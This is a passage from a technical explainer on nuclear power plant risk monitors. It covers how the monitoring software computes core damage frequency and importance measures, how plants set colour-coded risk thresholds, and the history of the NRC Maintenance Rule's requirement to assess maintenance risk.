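One shortcut is to solve the model once, store the cut sets and put new probabilities into them whenever the configuration changes. The arithmetic is quick, but the list may lack cut sets that matter, as PRISIM's could. For example, a program might discard every cut set with a frequency below 10⁻¹⁰ per year. It would then drop a cut set that combines an initiating event occurring 0.01 times a year with three failures that each have a probability of 0.001, because its frequency is 10⁻¹¹ per year. If two of the three components are later out of service together, only one failure is needed, and the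 frequency rises to 10⁻⁵ per year. The monitor's result would omit this contribution, which equals half the baseline CDF of the invented plant.

Discarding cut sets always makes the calculated risk too low. A full solution also discards small cut sets, but only after the outages are in the model, so it would keep the cut set in the example.

Stored cut sets can also overstate the risk. Suppose the list contains the combinations {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. When A is out of service, the failure of B and C is enough to cause the accident, so {B, C, D} is redundant, but a program that only changes the probabilities still counts both.

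In SAPHIRE, the NRC's own program, the choice between the two methods can depend on how the analyst enters a failure. If the analyst sets the event to TRUE, the program removes the irrelevant branches and generates new cut sets, whereas a probability of 1.0, which also means "failed", makes it recalculate the old ones. The NRC tells its analysts to use TRUE in nearly all cases, partly because it also adjusts the common-cause probabilities. RiskWatcher's designers also rejected stored lists, because the accident scenarios behind them would be incomplete after the plant changed operating mode.

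The quickest method is to solve many configurations in advance and look up the answer in a table. The result is as accurate as a full solution, provided that the table includes today's configuration and the model has not changed. However, covering every likely configuration is difficult. For 50 components, solving every single outage and every pair at three minutes each would take about 64 hours. Adding every group of three would bring the total to 43 days, and the table would have to be recalculated after each update of the PRA. A shorter list can still help planners. The IAEA suggested listing the critical combinations to avoid and revising the list whenever the plant's design or operation changes.

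Even a full solution usually contains approximations. Most programs use the rare-event approximation, which adds up the cut sets as if no two could occur at once. An alternative formula, the min-cut upper bound, allows for overlaps, but according to *Can We Trust PSA?* it is suitable only when every basic event has a probability below about 0.01 and the model contains no NOT logic. Diesel B, at 0.061 after A has failed, is well above that limit.

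Programs also tend to treat the success of a safety system as certain, because its probability is normally close to one. This assumption may no longer hold when equipment is out of service. According to the NRC's handbook, the results may change significantly once the probability of success falls below 0.95.

Measuring these errors requires an exact answer for comparison, and for a long time nobody could calculate one for a large plant model. Binary decision diagrams can give the exact probability without a list of cut sets. A diagram branches on one basic event at a time, into failed and working, and merges branches that lead to the same result. In the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* for an advisory committee meeting, a speaker described a small diagram with 37,000 nodes that represented a billion cut sets. The speaker also said that a researcher named Nusbaumer had used the technique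 to solve a very large fault tree for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, without discarding anything.

### What to restore and what to protect

The CDF shows only how high the risk is, so the monitor also calculates importance measures to guide staff in lowering it. It does this either by changing one item at a time and solving the model again or by working from the cut sets.

For equipment that is already out, the useful measure is restoration worth, which is the present CDF divided by the CDF with that item back in service. Suppose that diesel A is in maintenance in the invented plant when a grid line also goes out of service, doubling the frequency of grid failure to 0.06 per year. The CDF is now 2.0 × 10⁻⁴:

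- diesel A returned: CDF 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, restoration worth 7.8
- grid line returned: CDF 1.07 × 10⁻⁴, restoration worth 1.9

The diesel should return to service first. The example also shows why staff cannot multiply the factors for separate outages to find their combined effect. Having only the grid line out raises the risk by a factor of 1.3, and having only the diesel out raises it by a factor of 5.4. Multiplying the two gives about 7, but having both out raises the risk by a factor of 10.

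For equipment that still works, staff look at the risk increase factor, also called risk achievement worth, which is the CDF with the item failed divided by the present CDF. With A in maintenance and the grid line intact, losing B as well would raise the CDF from 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻³, a factor of 28. This is a strong reason to keep people and work away from B until A returns to service.

A third measure, fractional contribution, is the share of the present CDF that involves a component or event. In the invented plant, loss of the grid accounts for 29 per cent of the baseline CDF but 87 per cent of the CDF while A is in maintenance, so switchyard work that would be acceptable in another week is best postponed. Fractional contribution can be small for something very reliable, such as the emergency batteries, even if losing it would be disastrous, so the risk increase factor is a better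 guide to what staff need to protect. Weglian adds that monitors can also rank operator actions and initiating events, which helps a shift supervisor decide what to brief the crew on.

RiskWatcher also calculates "test worth", the reduction in risk from testing a component now. A standby pump can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If such failures occur at a constant low rate λ and the pump is tested at intervals of T, the probability that it has failed rises from close to zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. An ordinary PRA uses the average, λT/2. Test worth is highest for important equipment that has not been tested for some time.

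Using test dates would improve common-cause estimates as well. If B ran successfully two weeks ago, a cause shared with A has had less time to develop than if B was last tested two months ago. Bäckström and colleagues report that RiskWatcher does not yet fully account for this when a component fails. They describe the current treatment as conservative and have not established how much difference the dates would make.

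### The main programs

Several software families do these calculations. EOOS, short for "equipment out of service", is part of a larger set of PRA tools called the Risk and Reliability Workstation. Safety Monitor does the same calculations and also displays the most important working components, recommends what to restore and evaluates planned schedules.

Phoenix is EPRI's current monitor. One panel lists the equipment that is out of service and any unusual line-ups or weather. Meters show the ratio of current to baseline CDF and the extra risk accumulated over time, and a status panel shows which systems have failed or lost some of their redundancy. Phoenix can also use decision trees based on the number of trains left for each safety function, an approach that plants often use during shutdown. Weglian names Paragon as another program of this type, in which users enter configuration changes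 and the software assesses the risk and helps them decide how to respond.

RiskWatcher uses models from RiskSpectrum's PRA program. Users can compare the risk curves of alternative schedules, and the monitor can take data from a plant's equipment-tagging system, electronic operator logs and maintenance schedule. RiskSpectrum's product page, *RiskWatcher*, also lists offshore oil and gas installations among the software's uses.

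The choices described above can matter more than which software a plant uses. Two plants with the same software can calculate different risks for the same failed diesel generator if one raises the common-cause failure probability and the other leaves it unchanged.

### Monitors for unplanned shutdowns

Much of the maintenance that barely affects the CDF can still cause an unplanned shutdown, or "trip". Some operators therefore use a trip monitor, which estimates the chance of a trip or a large loss of power output. A trip costs the owner electricity sales and can disturb the grid. It is also an initiating event, so avoiding it removes one way for an accident to begin.

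EPRI's *Development of a Risk Monitor for Assessing Plant Trips* (2002) explains that a plant trip monitor can use the same software as a core damage monitor but needs quite a different model. Analysts have to add equipment that a core damage model largely ignores, such as the main condenser, and redefine success. One feedwater pump may be enough to cool the reactor after a shutdown, but staying at full power may require all of them. Single failures therefore dominate the results, and in some configurations the model may return TRUE, meaning that the plant would trip.

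Adding up the cut sets causes little error for core damage, which is very rare, but it can overstate the risk of a plant trip, because the failures that can cause one are far more common. If three independent faults each had a 40 per cent chance of causing a trip in a given period, adding them would give an impossible 120 per cent, whereas the correct figure is 78 per cent. Failure rates taken from PRAs also tend to be too high for equipment that runs all the time. Plants may lack better data because staff often keep less detailed records of work on equipment that is not important to safety.

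San Onofre, one of the first plants with a risk monitor, began trials of a trip monitor in late 2001, using a modified version of Safety Monitor. The trip monitor counted any trip, or any fall in power of more than 10 per cent, that would follow within three minutes of a fault. The analysts modelled 17 systems and identified about 120 plant procedures that could cause a trip. These procedures especially interested them because the chance that someone stops a nearby pump by mistake depends on the day's scheduled work, unlike the chance that the pump breaks down by itself, which changes little from day to day. They then adjusted the failure rates and human error probabilities until the results matched the plant's record of trips. This made the total realistic but could not show whether each individual rate was right, and the team planned a more formal data analysis for 2002.

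EPRI estimated that a simple model would take four to six person-months and a complete one that covers individual components would take several person-years. The approach has spread beyond nuclear safety. *Risk Monitoring*, by Bäckström, He and colleagues, describes monitors for core damage, reactor trips and interruptions to drilling on an offshore oil rig.

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, linked its trip calculations to its PRA. One program updated failure and repair data using Bayes' theorem and sorted the predicted trips into the PRA's categories of initiating event, so the results could be used in the estimate of core damage. Operators used a separate spreadsheet tool to plan maintenance within limits on the predicted number of trips and the amount of electricity lost.

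## Risk thresholds and the actions they trigger

A plant can use a calculated CDF for daily decisions once it has decided which values require action. Most plants divide the scale into coloured bands, usually green, yellow, orange and red, and attach rules to each colour. The bands can apply to the risk at a given moment or to the risk that builds up over time, and the same job can be red on one scale and green on the other.

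### Level and accumulation

An instantaneous measure shows how high the risk is now. The usual one is a ratio:

risk ratio = CDF / baseline CDF

A cumulative measure also takes account of how long the risk stays high. The incremental core damage probability (ICDP) is the rise in CDF multiplied by the time spent in the configuration:

ICDP = (CDF − baseline CDF) × time in years

Incremental core damage probability (ICDP) relates to core damage frequency (CDF) much as distance relates to speed. On a graph of CDF against time, the ICDP is the area between the curve and the baseline. If the plant's configuration changes several times in a week, the software calculates the area for each period and adds them up.

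This arithmetic assumes that twice the time means twice the added risk. In NRC's *467th Meeting* (1999), the transcript of an advisory committee's discussion of maintenance risk, two members doubted that this holds for short periods, partly because of human error, but thought the effect was probably small.

Weglian gives typical bands for both measures:

| Colour | CDF as a multiple of baseline | ICDP | Response |
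|---|---|---|---|
| Green | below 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | Normal work controls |
| Yellow | 2 to 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Greater awareness of risk, some extra precautions |
| Orange | 10 to 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | More precautions |
| Red | above 20 | above 10⁻⁵ | Never entered voluntarily; close control until risk falls or the plant shuts down |

An ICDP of 10⁻⁶ is an extra one-in-a-million chance of core damage. The hypothetical two-diesel plant has a baseline CDF of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so it accumulates the same risk in 18 days with nothing out of service.

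### Limits in the industry guideline

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, also uses the ICDP values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Its *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which engineers usually call NUMARC 93-01, advises plants on how to comply with the federal maintenance rule. Below 10⁻⁶, normal work controls are enough. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, staff should consider factors that the model leaves out and take risk management actions, such as briefing operators or postponing other work. Plants should not normally choose to enter a configuration whose ICDP would exceed 10⁻⁵.

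The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, at 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They apply to the rise in LERF multiplied by how long it lasts. Some outages affect LERF much more than CDF, so a job can be acceptable on CDF but not on LERF.

The guideline also advises careful thought before a plant voluntarily enters any configuration with a CDF above 10⁻³ per year. Any such period should be very short, and staff should understand which events are causing the risk. With both diesels out, the invented plant has a CDF of 3.0 × 10⁻³ per year, but its ICDP stays below 10⁻⁶ for almost three hours. Under a cumulative limit alone, a two-hour loss of all diesel power would therefore count as routine.

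In 1999, NRC staff regarded this ceiling as provisional because the agency had not decided whether momentary risk needed a cap. The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, admired the industry for adopting a cap voluntarily. The agency endorsed the guideline's revised section on maintenance risk in May 2000, according to NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018). The ceiling remained in the guideline's 2015 edition.

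Many monitors do not calculate fire risk, so NEI offers a simpler test for equipment that protects against fire. The test is based on how long the equipment will be out of service and whether the plant still has a "success path", a set of working equipment that can prevent core damage. If at least one path remains, normal controls are enough for up to 30 days. If none remains, staff should take risk management actions if the outage lasts more than three days, and avoid the configuration if it would last more than 30 days.

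Plants are not required to use these numbers. A plant can instead limit the increase in CDF and LERF, either as an absolute amount or relative to its own baseline, or base its limits on the number of safety systems still available.

### Two jobs on both scales

Suppose that technicians at the invented plant take diesel A out for 14 days of planned maintenance. The CDF rises to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ per year, 5.4 times the baseline, and the ICDP is:

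(1.07 × 10⁻⁴ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁵) × 14/365 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁶

Later, a different combination of outages raises the CDF to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year, but for only 12 hours:

(5.0 × 10⁻⁴ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.5/365 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁷

| Configuration | Duration | Multiple of baseline | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A in maintenance | 14 days | 5.4 (yellow) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ (yellow) |
| Second configuration | 12 hours | 25 (red) | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ (green) |

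Under the ratio threshold, the plant should never choose to enter the second configuration, even though the job adds only a fifth as much risk as the diesel maintenance and needs no special precautions under the threshold for accumulated risk.

The cumulative result is the better estimate of how much harm the job might do, but it depends on the job finishing on time. If the work runs past 18 hours, the ICDP passes 10⁻⁶ and the job's rating turns yellow. After about a week it turns red. The ratio is red from the first minute, when the staff can still change their plans, and it does not depend on an estimate of how long the work will take.

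The ratio has the opposite weakness with long jobs, because a configuration just below twice the baseline stays green indefinitely. At the invented plant, the ICDP of such a configuration would reach 10⁻⁶ after 18 days and 10⁻⁵ after six months. EPRI's *Review of Current Practices for Establishing Configuration Risk Management Thresholds* (2003) covers 40 plant sites, 39 of them in the United States. Half of the 40 either set no time limit on green configurations or required no particular action in them.

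At that time, 88 per cent of the sites used instantaneous CDF as their main measure and 85 per cent had no cumulative thresholds, although many took duration into account in other ways. Some sites had calculated in advance how long a configuration in each colour could last before its ICDP reached 10⁻⁶. Weglian reported that by July 2026 most US utilities were moving to cumulative thresholds.

That change relaxes the rules for short jobs, because instantaneous thresholds are usually much stricter. Three days of maintenance on diesel A would be yellow by ratio, but its ICDP of 7 × 10⁻⁷ is green. A plant can use both measures by showing both colours or acting on the worse of the two, as EPRI suggested in 2003.

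### When a safer plant gets a worse colour

With ratio bands, a safety improvement can move a maintenance job into a higher risk band. Suppose the owner of the invented plant improves its fire protection and cuts the total frequency of accidents that do not involve the grid and diesels from 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The baseline CDF falls to 8.7 × 10⁻⁶. With diesel A in maintenance, the CDF is now 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is lower than before the improvement but 11 times the new baseline, so the job moves from yellow to orange. Its ICDP is still 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, because the diesel outage adds the same amount of risk as before.

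Weglian describes a way to keep an instantaneous measure without this effect. The plant sets the yellow threshold at the CDF that would produce an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ in seven days, and the orange threshold at the CDF that would do so in three:

- yellow: baseline + 10⁻⁶ × 365/7 = baseline + 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year
- orange: baseline + 10⁻⁶ × 365/3 = baseline + 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year

Before the improvement, the yellow band at the invented plant would start at 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 3.6 times the baseline. Afterwards, it would start at 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 7 times the new baseline. The diesel maintenance would be yellow in both cases.

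Ratios can still be useful at plants whose baseline is very low. At a plant with a baseline of 10⁻⁶ per year, a configuration at 20 times that level could last 19 days before its ICDP reached 10⁻⁶. EPRI noted that managers of such plants may prefer ratios because the guideline's limits would let them leave equipment out of service for a long time. Ratios are also easier to explain to staff.

The disagreement is partly about what the bands are for. If they exist to limit the risk to the public, the same added probability of core damage should get the same colour at every plant. But at the 1999 meeting, NEI's Tony Petrangelo said the aim was to keep each plant's average CDF about where it already was, whether that was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per year. A ratio suits that aim better, although safer plants then have to meet stricter limits.

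### When to reset the total

Incremental core damage probability keeps growing while equipment is out of service, so a plant that uses it needs a rule for resetting the total to zero. According to Weglian, the plant can reset it every week, to match its work schedule, or whenever the risk falls close enough to the baseline.

A weekly reset is simple, but it divides the risk from a long job among separate totals. During the 14-day diesel outage, the total would pass 10⁻⁶ on the fifth day and turn yellow. It would return to green at the end of the week, while the diesel was still out of service, and turn yellow again four days later. If the outage lasted 30 days, the ICDP would reach 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is orange, but no weekly total would exceed 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

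Resetting the risk total when the plant returns to its baseline keeps all the risk from one job in the same total. However, if a second job always starts before the first one ends, the plant never returns to its baseline and the total keeps rising. EPRI recommended counting overlapping planned jobs as one configuration, from the moment the first item goes out of service until the last one returns. Otherwise a plant could stay within its limits by dividing one large outage into several small ones on paper. Any risk management actions should stay in place for the whole period.

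Emergent work complicates this rule. If a pump breaks before a planned job starts, staff should add the risks of the breakdown and the job and, if the total is too high, postpone the job. If the pump breaks halfway through the job, EPRI would count the two risks separately, because the planners had used the best information available when the job began. The instantaneous thresholds still apply to the combined risk. If the breakdown raises the risk significantly, staff should also compare the combined ICDP with the upper limit of 10⁻⁵. Stopping the planned job early may not be the best response, since the equipment may already be dismantled.

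Either reset rule can miss a slow build-up over the year. If the invented plant added just under 10⁻⁶ every week, it would stay green but add about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ over the year, raising its total risk to 3.6 times the baseline. Some plants therefore also total the added risk over a month, a quarter or a year. One site in the EPRI survey limited the weekly addition to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, so that its average CDF would rise by no more than 18 per cent.

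These longer limits can also be too tight. If a plant must keep every week at or below its yearly average, the average falls, and the next update of the PRA makes the limit stricter. The limit cannot keep falling for long because maintenance accounts for only part of the risk. EPRI proposed a limit of perhaps several times the average for a single week and at most twice the average for a quarter. It also warned that staff close to a limit might put off maintenance just to keep the total down, which could harm the plant later.

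### Different plants, different colours

During diesel maintenance, the invented plant has a CDF of 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ per year. This would have been red at one site in the 2003 survey, where red began at 10⁻⁴, but green at another, where yellow began at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Much of the difference comes from the sites' baseline CDFs, which were 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, respectively.

EPRI considered the thresholds fairly consistent among similar plants. For pressurised water reactors, the most common American design, yellow thresholds ranged from 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a factor of three, when the plants' models included external events. For comparable boiling water reactors, they ranged from 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a factor of nine.

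The meaning of the colours varied too. Nearly half of the sites said they never entered red voluntarily, while others allowed it with senior managers' approval. The sites that allowed it tended to start red at a lower level, 10 to 40 times the baseline, compared with 20 to 400 times at the sites that did not. A planned entry into red at one plant could therefore involve less risk than a planned entry into orange at another. Most sites used four colours, but 13 per cent used three, with no orange band.

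How easily a plant moved out of green also depended on its design and on how analysts had modelled it. At 82 per cent of the sites, taking a single component out of service could change the colour. At pressurised water reactors, the component was typically a diesel or a feedwater pump, and losing it turned the plant yellow. At one of these reactors, taking out a type of relay that detects low voltage or frequency was alone enough to turn the plant red.

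NEI defended this variety at the 1999 meeting, where its representative Biff Bradley said that plants had put much thought into fitting their methods to their own risk profiles, and asked that inspectors not push them all towards the same method. EPRI wanted more consistency, so that plants could compare their programmes and regulators would have more confidence in them. Because of the differences EPRI found, the number of yellow or orange days is a poor way to compare plants, though it can still show a trend at a single plant if the model and thresholds stay the same.

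### What staff do when risk is raised

The first precaution is to plan the work so that risky combinations do not occur. NEI also lists actions that make people more aware of any extra risk that is unavoidable. The shift crew discusses and approves the job, a supervisor briefs the technicians on the risks, and the engineer responsible for the system attends. Higher colours usually require approval from more senior people. Several sites in the EPRI survey required a written contingency plan and the plant manager's consent for orange, and one site allowed no more than 36 hours of orange a week.

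Technicians can also shorten the job by collecting the parts beforehand, practising on a mock-up and working around the clock. They can prepare a plan for returning the equipment to service quickly if it is needed.

Staff can also keep other work away from diesel B and the switchyard while diesel A is out, or provide a substitute for diesel A, such as a temporary generator.

Most of these actions leave the calculated CDF unchanged. The model gives diesel B the same 3.1 per cent chance of failing whether or not anyone has closed off its room, and it normally uses the same probability of operator error before and after a briefing. The guideline does not require plants to quantify the benefit, because many of the actions deal with things the model cannot represent.

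Some actions do lower the calculated risk. Finishing the diesel maintenance in 8 days instead of 14 reduces the ICDP from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, although the CDF during the work stays the same. A temporary generator can lower the CDF if analysts add it to the model. If the generator had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the CDF with diesel A out would fall from 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the job would be green by ratio.

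At the 1999 meeting, committee member George Apostolakis worried that this could discourage plants from using a PRA. A plant with no calculation might tell its staff to be alert, and the NRC would accept that as managing the risk. A plant that had calculated an ICDP of 8 × 10⁻⁷ against a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ might propose the same action and then have to prove that it lowered the ICDP. NRC staff replied that the calculation was only one input to the decision, and that plants without a risk monitor had less freedom because they could use only combinations of outages analysed in advance.

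Under the guideline, a yellow result obliges staff to act but not to make the result green again, which avoids the problem that Apostolakis described. However, the monitor shows the same yellow whether or not staff have taken precautions such as closing off diesel B and briefing the crew, so supervisors and inspectors have to check directly that the precautions are in place.

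## The Maintenance Rule and daily maintenance planning

The Maintenance Rule, section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations, requires American plants to assess the risk of maintenance before they start it and to manage any increase, though they can choose their own risk thresholds. The NRC only recommended the assessment when it issued the rule in 1991. It made the assessment compulsory from November 2000, after finding that plants could obey every regulation and still have short periods of high risk.

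### A recommendation in 1991

In the 1980s, many unplanned shutdowns at American reactors began with faults in equipment outside the safety systems, and NRC regulations did not cover most of this equipment. L. Joseph Callan, then the NRC's most senior staff official, traced the Maintenance Rule to this problem in *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (1997), his report to the agency's commissioners.

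The rule covers all safety equipment. It also covers other equipment that staff rely on in an accident or use in the emergency procedures, or whose failure could disable a safety system or shut down the reactor. One site had left out its cooling towers, although a fault in them had caused one shutdown and nearly caused another.

Operators must set performance goals for equipment covered by the Maintenance Rule and correct whatever falls short, unless they can show that preventive maintenance already keeps it reliable. At least every 24 months, they must also check that they are not doing too much maintenance, since a diesel generator that technicians overhaul every month may rarely fail but is often unavailable.

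The rule lets operators set their own goals, and some early ones were poor. Inspectors found sites that allowed every system the same number of failures, regardless of how often it had to run. Two failures in 200 starts may be acceptable for a diesel, but two in 20 are not. In some cases, equipment could stay within the limit while being much less reliable than the site's own risk analysis assumed.

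NRC teams had also found in the late 1980s that planners commonly ignored risk when they scheduled maintenance. The 1991 rule dealt with this in one sentence, under which operators "should" consider all the equipment out of service and judge the overall effect on safety. The NRC deliberately chose "should", which creates no legal duty, but the explanation published with the rule gives no clear reason for the choice. According to that explanation, assessments could range from "simple deterministic judgments to the use of on-line living PRA", and the NRC expected them to improve over time.

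Operators had five years to prepare before the rule took effect in July 1996. A few did little until the last year, and inspectors found weak programmes at their plants.

### Risk spikes at plants that obeyed the rules

By then, operators were doing much more maintenance while their reactors ran. Work done at power does not have to wait for a refuelling outage, so the outage can be shorter. The NRC thought that deregulation of electricity prices was adding to the pressure to do maintenance this way.

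Senior NRC managers who visited plants in mid-1994 found that some operators took equipment in several systems out of service at once, as long as the technical specifications allowed it. Planners, shift crews and plant managers often did not understand which systems or combinations mattered most. Most plants had recently studied their own accident risks at the NRC's request, but they made little use of the results in planning.

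In *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)*, Callan (1998) explained why the specifications gave too little protection. A completion time gives staff a reasonable period to repair one item that has failed at random, and does not account for staff removing several items on purpose. The plant's ability to withstand the worst single failure did not cover such outages either, because if technicians have dismantled one train, a single failure in the other can leave the plant with neither.

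Callan (1997) told the commissioners in *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule* that some plants had a low baseline risk with brief but significant "spikes" during maintenance. These plants were complying with the regulations.

The NRC inspected every site to see how it was applying the rule. All the sites had a programme for assessing maintenance risk, even though the law did not require one, but many of the programmes had gaps:

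| Result | Reports issued by May 1997 | Reports issued by April 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites inspected | 21 | 50 |
| Missed one or more assessments | 5 | 5 |
| Weaknesses, but no missed assessment found | 11 | 19 |
| No weaknesses | 5 | 26 |

The five sites that missed assessments were Cooper, D.C. Cook, Grand Gulf, Perry and Surry. Two sites failed to do some of them. At another, equipment broke down after the planners had frozen the schedule but before the work began. A fourth site added jobs after it had analysed the schedule. The fifth relied on a table of approved combinations that left out some of the out-of-service equipment, and the true risk was significantly higher than the table indicated.

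At the five sites with no weaknesses in 1997, PRA specialists took part in every stage of planning and talked regularly with the operations staff. These sites could also deal with emergent work, usually by solving a model for the new configuration or by consulting the specialists.

The later totals include the earlier ones. If the NRC counted in the same way both times, 21 of the 29 sites added between the two reports had no weaknesses, and none had missed an assessment. Some operators may have learned from the first inspections. But in the 1998 paper "weakness" meant only a serious problem, while in the 1997 paper it also covered minor gaps in training, so the change in definition may explain part of the improvement.

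Inspectors concluded that some of the plants at the five sites had been at substantially greater risk than their staff realised. They had looked at only a small sample of the maintenance at each site, and they did not calculate the risk of every configuration that the sites had failed to assess.

### From "should" to "shall"

In 1997 Callan gave the commissioners three options. They could leave the rule unchanged, since operators were already treating the recommendation as a requirement, but the NRC would then have no power to act if an operator stopped doing so. They could change "should" to "shall", which would make the assessment enforceable but not improve the methods. Or they could rewrite the provision to set criteria for the methods and perhaps limits on the risk of a single outage or of all maintenance over a period.

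The full rewrite would have addressed every weakness inspectors had found, but Callan's staff thought it would overlap with other rules, impose a substantial burden and have less industry support. In December 1997 the commissioners chose the second option and broadened it to cover all planned maintenance, including repairs. This is why the regulation contains no numerical limits.

NEI had itself asked for "shall" in October 1997 and wanted the change to take effect immediately. The change would help some operators who wanted to use their assessment programmes to justify other freedoms, such as risk-based repair deadlines, because the NRC would not accept a voluntary programme as a basis for them.

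The 1998 draft of the amendment would have required operators to use the assessment to ensure that the plant did not enter "risk-significant configurations". The final text, paragraph (a)(4), instead requires them to "assess and manage the increase in risk" from the proposed work. A plant may therefore enter a risky configuration if its staff know about the risk and manage it. The NRC described the amendment's aim as preventing plants from inadvertently entering a condition of significant risk.

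The NRC published the amendment in July 1999 but delayed it until guidance was ready. It came into force on 28 November 2000.

### Questions from the advisory committee

In November 1999, NRC staff and NEI presented the draft guidance to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts. The NRC transcript records the dispute over whether plants with a PRA would face harder questions than plants without one, as well as doubts about what the amendment would achieve.

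Graham Wallis, a committee member, asked what "manage" meant. He wanted to know whether the NRC would expect a plant to do something if a job raised the probability of core damage a thousandfold for ten minutes, and how anyone could tell whether the plant had managed the risk. Richard Correia of the NRC staff replied that inspectors would look at the calculated risk and at the plant's preparations, such as contingency plans and backup equipment. Wallis called this a catch-all, because the NRC would judge afterwards whether the plant had managed the risk well.

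Mario Bonaca, another member, doubted that the simplest tools could handle several outages at once. Some plants used a matrix that showed the risk of losing any two systems. Bonaca gave the example of a plant with two emergency generators. Taking one out of service typically raises the risk by a factor of six or seven, but if the other is already out, the same step raises it by a factor of 40 to 60. The technical specifications forbid taking out both generators, but Bonaca expected similar jumps with less obvious combinations that no specification covers.

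Gary Holahan of the NRC answered that if staff wanted three items out of service and the table covered only pairs, they could not use the table. This works only if staff notice that they have gone beyond the table, and staff at one of the five sites had failed to notice.

Wallis also asked why the industry was accepting a tougher requirement. Tony Petrangelo of NEI said plants were already doing the assessments, so the amendment should change nothing in practice. But he conceded that the technical specifications alone would let a plant enter some very risky configurations. Biff Bradley, also of NEI, recalled a concern that operators might cut back their programmes under competitive pressure.

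Nobody calculated the amendment's safety benefit. Correia was not sure that it would reduce risk and said only that plants would keep risk at reasonable or relatively low levels. Thomas Kress, a committee member, did not think anyone could calculate the risk with and without the rule. George Apostolakis was convinced, even without an estimate, that the change was good.

The NRC had held four public meetings with NEI on the guidance. When the chairman, Dana Powers, asked whether members of the public had played a significant part, Correia said nobody outside the nuclear industry had. Both thought the subject was probably too specialised.

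The NRC and NEI had not yet settled how to treat maintenance that a plant repeats year after year. A single outage raises risk temporarily, but regular outages raise the plant's average risk for as long as they continue. In its draft, NEI judged this increase as a percentage of the plant's existing risk, while NRC staff wanted operators to use the agency's guidelines for permanent changes. Apostolakis warned that averaging over the year could hide the short spikes in risk that had led to the amendment.

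### What paragraph (a)(4) requires

Plants must assess risk before any maintenance activity, including tests and repairs, whether the reactor is running or shut down. A routine test that disables a pump for an hour needs an assessment, just as a two-week overhaul does.

An operator can assess everything that the Maintenance Rule covers or limit the assessment to equipment that a risk-based method has shown to be important to public safety. NEI had lobbied hard for the option to limit it because this rewards operators for having a PRA. Holahan estimated that the limit might remove two-thirds to three-quarters of the equipment. Under NEI's method, the assessment still includes everything in the plant's Level 1 PRA and anything else that a panel of experts at the plant considers highly important. The panel can add equipment that matters only for containing radioactivity or for surviving an external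 hazard.

The rule does not require a PRA calculation in every case. Staff can use judgement, a table of combinations, a risk monitor or a mixture of these. Powers thought the guidance made it fairly easy to deal with one or two components out of service, and that the work became complicated only with more. According to NRC staff, every plant was using some PRA-based tool for maintenance at power by 1999. For shutdown, the NRC encouraged plants to use a PRA if they had one but could not require it.

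The Maintenance Rule covers ordinary equipment if a plant's emergency procedures use it, so the rule's scope can grow when those procedures change. After the Fukushima accident, American operators adopted strategies known as FLEX, which rely partly on portable pumps and generators. The industry therefore had to revise its guideline to explain how the rule applies when emergency procedures refer to FLEX.

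Plants that sort their equipment by risk can drop much of the rule's performance monitoring for less important items, but they must still comply with paragraph (a)(4) for those items.

### One job at a two-reactor site

In *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant*, Moreno, Tirsun and Trull (2019) describe how a two-reactor American site plans its maintenance. The site uses EOOS as its risk monitor when the reactors are at power. Their example includes maintenance on an auxiliary feedwater pump, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails.

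Scheduling starts eight weeks before the work. Four weeks before the work, the schedulers pass their draft to the work week coordinator, who is responsible for all maintenance that week. The coordinator enters the planned outages in the monitor and looks for peaks in risk. In the example, the draft has the feedwater pump out of service at the same time as a pump in the cooling-water system that serves other plant equipment. The combination is yellow, which the site allows but avoids where it can. The two jobs do not need to overlap, so the coordinator schedules one after the other, and both are then green.

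Separating jobs can reduce the total risk as well as the peak. Suppose that the invented plant has three days of maintenance on diesel A and three days of work on a grid line that doubles the frequency of grid failure. The incremental core damage probability (ICDP) is:

- both jobs together: (2.0 × 10⁻⁴ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁵) × 3/365 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶
- diesel alone: (1.07 × 10⁻⁴ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁵) × 3/365 ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁷
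- grid line alone: (2.6 × 10⁻⁵ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁵) × 3/365 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

Doing the jobs separately takes six days instead of three but adds only about half as much risk, because it avoids days when a grid failure is more likely and only one diesel is available.

A week before the work, a risk analyst checks the schedule for jobs that the coordinator left out and for less obvious effects, such as switchyard work that could cut off the grid supply. The analyst also looks for work on one reactor that affects the other. This matters because each reactor has its own EOOS model and the two are not linked, so if a shared system goes out of service, someone has to enter the outage in both. For any work above green, the analyst can propose risk management actions.

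The coordinator then presents the schedule to the director of work management, who questions the order of the jobs and checks that the coordinator understands the risks. Once the director approves the schedule, it is ready for the following week.

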